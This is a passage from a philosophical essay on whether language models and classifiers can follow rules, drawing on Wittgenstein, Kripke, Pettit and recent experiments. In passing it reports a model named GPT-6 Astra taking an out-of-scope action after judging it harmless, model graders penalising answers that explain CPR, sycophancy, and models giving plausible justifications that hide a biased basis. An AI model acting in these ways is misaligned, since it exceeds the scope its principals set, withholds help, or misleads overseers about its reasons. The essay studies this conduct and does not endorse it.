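Many versions of the objection rest on the idea that a network can't follow rules because it only fits curves, multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this the redescription fallacy. One could argue in the same way that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is only neurons firing. A low-level description of a system counts against a capacity only if there is also evidence that systems of that kind can't have it.

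Such evidence sometimes exists. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical results showing that transformers of a given design cannot perform certain computations unless engineers modify them or change how they are run. The fallacy is to draw the conclusion without such evidence. Millière and Buckner identify two mistakes in the step from "developers trained it to predict words" to "all it does is predict words". The first is to overlook the later stages of training, which reward other things. The second is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does.

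Tanswell and Berg come close to this when they write that newer techniques leave the "inherently statistical nature" of a model's outputs unchanged. The description may be accurate, but a proof's validity depends on its steps, so a statistical process can still produce a valid proof. Their conclusion is about whether mathematicians are justified in trusting a model, so this point weakens it less than it would weaken a claim about what models can't do.

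Avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that any model follows a rule. Describing a music box at a higher level than its moving parts doesn't make it able to improvise. A network learns by fitting finite and faulty data, as Jones did for the most part, but finding out what either can do with a new sum takes further evidence.

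## What taking part in a practice requires

Neither a network's outputs nor its inner workings show what makes some outputs correct. Many philosophers look for the explanation in shared practices. On their view, 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 because of how people teach, check and correct sums, and a system follows the rule for addition only if it has some part in that practice. This gives critics of machine learning a stronger argument than pointing out that training examples are finite and faulty, because a system could learn from perfect data and still take no part in any practice.

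### Wittgenstein on obeying a rule

In section 202 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein writes that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. Suppose a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and the only test of a correct entry is that it seems correct to him. He can never discover that an entry is wrong, so there is no difference between following his rule and believing he follows it.

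The remark responds to a paradox. With enough ingenuity, a person can interpret a rule so that any action fits it, and a second interpretation meant to settle the first needs interpreting too. Wittgenstein concludes that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they call obeying or breaking the rule in actual cases. A walker who comes to a signpost usually doesn't interpret it. She has learned to go the way it points. He adds that this training explains only how she came to react as she does, and that she goes by the signpost only because there is a custom of using signposts. If a fallen branch happened to point left and she turned left, she would move just as she would at a signpost, but she would not be following a sign.

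People pass customs on through examples. A teacher continues a pattern, a pupil copies it, and the teacher responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement. If the pupil keeps asking why the pattern goes on that way, the teacher soon runs out of reasons and can only say that this is what he does. A person can therefore follow a rule without an ultimate justification for it, so lacking one doesn't show that a machine can't follow a rule.

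### The community answer to Kripke's sceptic

Kripke builds on these remarks to answer his sceptic, who asked what makes Jones mean addition by "plus" and not quus. He concedes that no fact about Jones does, and asks instead when other people may say she means addition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they may say so if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if her mistakes are not often bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, whereas forgetting to carry would seem to come from the same procedure. The distinction matters in practice because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* concludes that attributing a meaning to someone's words always involves a community of speakers who respond alike, so there can be no private language.

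A system can make some mistakes and still pass this test. Most of GPT-5's mistakes in long addition were misaligned digits or wrong carries, which any schoolteacher would recognise. People who applied Kripke's test to its answers alone would have fair grounds for saying that GPT-5 means addition. A classifier that labels a duck on grass a landbird does worse on the test, because no competent birdwatcher makes that mistake.

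The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents a serious objection. If there are no facts about what anyone means or which rules they follow, there is no fact about whether people follow the rule for saying that Jones means addition. The sceptic can also ask whether the community means plus or quus, because its whole record of agreement fits both. The community answer therefore probably fails as a full solution to Kripke's problem, but it still describes well how people tell correct answers from incorrect ones in practice.

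### Pettit's three steps

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit asks how creatures like humans, but without the ability to follow rules, could come to follow them. He concentrates on basic rules, which people apply without a definition, as when they judge that something is a game or that a coat is red. He holds that actively following such a rule means consciously and intentionally trying to apply it correctly, knowing that one may fail.

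Pettit begins with sensitisation. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors comes to peck at triangular doors of any colour. He is willing to say that the pigeon, or a simple robot that behaved the same way, believes a door is triangular. But the pigeon can't think about triangularity itself, so it can't try to track it.

When creatures act together, they come to attend to kinds of thing. Creatures that hunt together have to settle on a kind of animal to hunt, and each has to assume that the others recognise that kind too. They may well give it a name, such as "tigroo". But if one says "tigroo" and another disagrees, both may walk away, because each uses the word whenever its own sensitivity prompts it to and so has no reason to think it has made a mistake.

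Teacher and learner assume that they are tracking the same pattern, so when they disagree, they conclude that one of them has missed it, perhaps because of distance or poor eyesight. They can then ask others and usually accept the majority's view. Pettit treats that view as evidence about the pattern. He thinks it makes an answer correct only where convention alone decides, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box. In other cases a whole generation can be wrong, which Kripke's appeal to agreement has trouble explaining.

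People rarely think about all this when they apply a rule. Pettit compares habit to cattle that a cowboy lets wander, ready to step in if one strays. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato will notice when they bite into it, and then look more carefully.

An invented history of this kind shows one way rule-following could arise, but not that it is the only way. Pettit ends by challenging readers to say what else rule-following could be, but he does not prove that there is no alternative. He also allows that a solitary individual could in principle notice that her responses vary and correct for whatever disturbed them, though he thinks it unlikely.

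A bird classifier is roughly at the pigeon's stage, and skewed photographs make it respond to the wrong pattern. Language models don't fit neatly into any of the stages. Unlike a pigeon, they can discuss a kind of thing as a kind and treat a disagreement as a sign that someone is mistaken, but nobody has established whether they do anything consciously.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* argues that much simpler agents already meet Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, his term for an activity in which words have their use. The agents used signals regularly in a coordinated task, and reward supplied a public standard of correctness. On Pettit's account, these agents are at about the same stage as the hunters. A failed signal lowers the reward and so changes an agent's behaviour, but the agent need not treat the signal as a mistake about something the agents share.

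### The case against machines

In a 1998 book on Wittgenstein and artificial intelligence, the philosopher Stuart Shanker argued that computers can only follow rules mechanically and lack the flexibility of people. He quoted Wittgenstein's remark that the laws of inference do not compel a person as rails compel a locomotive. In the 1970s, Hubert Dreyfus argued that what a rule requires depends on context, and that people recognise the relevant context because they share a form of life, with its needs, skills and habits. He doubted that programmers could write all of this down.

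Dreyfus's argument works best against programs with handwritten rules. Language models learn much of their sensitivity to context from text, without anyone specifying it. Dreyfus later considered neural networks and doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had human needs and something like a human body. His doubt is a claim about inductive bias, so experiments can test it.

Shanker's word "mechanically" could mean that physical processes determine each step, which may also be true of brains. It could instead mean that a system cannot adjust to correction or changed circumstances, which is true of a pocket calculator but has to be checked for other systems. It can't just mean that a machine doesn't deliberate, because Wittgenstein says that he, too, obeys a rule "blindly" and does not choose.

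*Asymmetric Communication* adds, following Kripke, that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as applying a rule correctly to new cases. Barman and colleagues apply a similar idea to testing. Other speakers hold a person to a rule by continually correcting them, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with judgments already recorded. Nobody can argue during the test that an unexpected answer deserves credit. Barman and colleagues also note that a practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't show what ability produces them.

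This is a sound criticism of benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the models take part in no practice. A student taking a written exam is also graded against a fixed answer key. She belongs to the practice because people question her, correct her and rely on her outside the exam. People also question and correct language models when using them, so researchers can examine how well the models handle each part of these exchanges.

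### Going on as others do

A participant in a practice has to be able to continue it as the others would. Overfitting and dataset bias damage this ability directly. But a newcomer also has to work out the practice's many unwritten local conventions. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call this normative competence, the ability to discern from interaction alone which norms a community enforces.

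The researchers placed a small language model, Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, in a debate with two established agents that ran on GPT-5-nano. The agents discussed difficult exam questions, and the newcomer did better when it could see the others' reasoning. It could see this only if its own message obeyed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise it received only "No response." The researchers used 48 such norms, chosen to be arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't already know them from its training data.

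A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates largely failed to learn the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a leading model. Results improved greatly when the researchers added a separate component that studied the transcripts and edited the newcomer's draft to fit the norms. Performance still varied a lot between kinds of norm.

The researchers then gave individual agents habits that the community didn't enforce. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, while the other agents' habits included a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component treated all four as required in every response. In general, the better a system followed the real norm, the more it copied the irrelevant habits. Designs that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat less.

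This resembles overfitting to a small sample of behaviour. Yet a newcomer that copies everything also satisfies the norm, and nobody punishes it for the extras, so copying everything was a reasonable strategy in this setting. In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues limited responses to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so copying these habits left less room for the answer. In nearly all the designs, accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which preschoolers copied fewer of them when copying had a drawback.

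The experiment is good evidence of a weakness in separating norms from habits, but it tested an unusually hard case. The rejections came without explanation, and the newcomer had to learn by watching and taking part, whereas a new employee can usually ask a colleague what she did wrong.

### Correction and reasons

Training on human ratings makes models responsive to human correction before anyone uses them. Corrections made during use seldom last beyond the conversation, but this is because of how developers deploy models, so cleaner data would not fix it. Biased ratings cause a different problem by making models sycophantic. A model that accepts false corrections no longer helps people find out who is wrong.

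Participants also correct one another. Language models do this on a large scale when developers use them to grade other models' answers. Their judgments often agree with people's, but they can apply a rule's wording against its purpose, as the judges did when they marked down answers for explaining CPR in an emergency. Dataset bias matters more in a grader than in an ordinary participant because a grader passes its bias on to every model it grades. The established agents' refusals in the debate experiment were part of the researchers' protocol, so they are not evidence that models enforce norms on their own.

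Giving reasons involves both reporting what led to an answer and offering a justification that others can check, as a mathematician does with a proof. Models are often bad at the reporting, and people are worse at it than they think. A model can still justify an answer well without being able to report how it got there, since a proof is valid however its author found it. Which ability matters more depends on the practice. Mathematicians mainly need the proof, but a rejected loan applicant wants to know what counted against her. If a model has learned from biased decisions to mark down applicants with certain surnames, it may offer a plausible justification that never mentions surnames. Bias therefore makes honest reporting more important, and it can leave the model's ability to construct arguments intact.

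### Cases that no rule foresaw

No set of rules covers every situation. The philosophers José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya, who applied Wittgenstein's ideas to the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, give an example from chess. Each player has one minute to move, and one of them accidentally knocks over some pieces and spends time putting them back. The rules may not specify whether that time counts. Officials could add a rule, but the new rule would have loopholes too.

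According to a 2024 framework, people use rules in roughly the same way because of three kinds of factor: individual psychology, membership of social groups, and a wider culture. People who share all three are likely to respond to a new case in similar ways. An order to "leave the room and do not leave the room" looks contradictory, but a listener who knows the speaker well might understand it as an order to stay and let her mind wander. On this account, machines process symbols by fixed formal steps that these factors do not influence.

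Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore recommend that developers show a system how people carry out commands in many contexts, along with information about those people. Trainers could also tell the system whether its response was satisfactory, without trying to put the reason into words, and the system would learn which verdicts go with which kinds of trainer. Alternatively, developers could build separate systems for different groups. Ordinary training on ratings also uses trainers' verdicts, but it usually pools them and so loses track of who gave each one. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya acknowledge that no experiments have tested their proposals yet.

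They also claim that machines cannot reassess a rule in a new situation as people do, and so need all the relevant guidelines in advance. Recent evidence makes this doubtful as a general claim. The models that explained CPR may not have weighed OpenAI's rule at all, but their answers served the rule's purpose better than its wording did. GPT-6 Astra did explicitly weigh a rule when it reasoned that an out-of-scope action was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

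Astra's case suggests that models can reassess a rule but may do it badly, reaching conclusions that the people who gave the rule would reject. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya propose to judge agreement between people and machines by performance, without asking what produces it, so they cannot consistently object that the model was still only executing formal steps.

Overfitting and bias cause many errors in unforeseen cases, where the training data contain no close example. A person's upbringing also influences her judgment in such cases, but she can often consult someone before she acts.

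### Responsibility

People who take part in a practice answer for what they do. A bank clerk who breaks the lending rules may have to explain herself, apologise, repay the loss or leave her job. These responses work partly because she cares about her income and reputation and will remember what happened. When a model breaks the rules, its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but nobody can make the model pay compensation, and it is unclear whether the model has anything at stake.

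At present, responsibility falls on people and organisations. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Faulty training data have almost no bearing on whether a model can be held responsible for its decisions. A model trained on flawless examples would be no more responsible than one trained on bad ones, and a clerk who learned prejudice from her colleagues is still responsible for her decisions. A model's lack of responsibility is therefore a better reason than overfitting or bias to deny that it is a full participant. But it doesn't rule out a lesser kind of participation. Young children count, ask for words and protest when others break the rules of a game long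 before adults hold them fully responsible.

### When a machine's habits become people's norms

A system can affect a community's rules without being answerable to them. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) describe how a language model's wording can turn from a mere regularity into a norm. They propose three signs of this: people correct departures from the wording as errors, people expect one another to use it, and institutions write it into templates, style guides or marking schemes.

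In their example, teachers adopt a model's phrases for describing good work, reuse them across classes and add them to the marking criteria. Students who write differently then lose marks. The teachers and the school made the phrases binding, so the model has no authority in this process. Neither the teachers nor the school needs to know where the phrases came from.

The paper is conceptual and doesn't claim that this has happened in any particular school. The evidence it cites so far is mostly about vocabulary. By one estimate, at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were processed with a language model. A study of unscripted speech found that words typical of such models have become more common. People also resist such words. "Delve", for example, became much rarer in one large collection of scientific abstracts after critics publicised it as a mark of ChatGPT.

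Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that many people now choose from the suggestions of the same few models, so their choices can shift a community's language in one direction without coordination. This complicates correcting a biased system by a community's standard. If a model is biased towards one style of argument and schools adopt that style as their criterion, the bias stops counting as an error. On a view that equates correctness with agreement, the bias has become the rule. On Pettit's view, the community could still be wrong about which arguments are good, though it would have fewer dissenters to help it find out.

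### Outsiders and partial members

People also learn practices from biased samples. A clerk who trained under strict loan officers in one branch learns to lend as they do. She still takes part in banking, as a competent member of a group whose standards differ from the bank's. A system trained on the same officers' decisions is in a similar position as far as its judgments go. Its labels are biased relative to the bank's rule, but they record decisions that the officers made and would have defended.

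No group of birdwatchers identifies ducks by the water behind them, so a classifier that uses this shortcut is not following a minority practice. Neither is a classifier that fits random errors in its labels, because no community labels things that way. These faults exclude a system from the practice in the cases they affect, but its other answers may still conform.

Language models usually combine material from many communities in very unequal amounts. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite findings that models' opinions match those of some demographic groups better than others, and that AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' prose towards Western styles. Like a person, such a model fits in more easily with some groups than with others. But it can be slightly foreign to every group, because its mixture of habits may not match any of theirs.

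People who know only part of a practice can usually learn more of it. A bank clerk who moves from the city to a country branch learns the local ways because her new colleagues notice her mistakes and have time to explain them. A model can do some of this within a conversation, but the debate experiment suggests that it may confuse the branch's rules with one colleague's habits. A lasting change requires new instructions or retraining, so country customers depend on someone at the bank noticing that their cases were missing.
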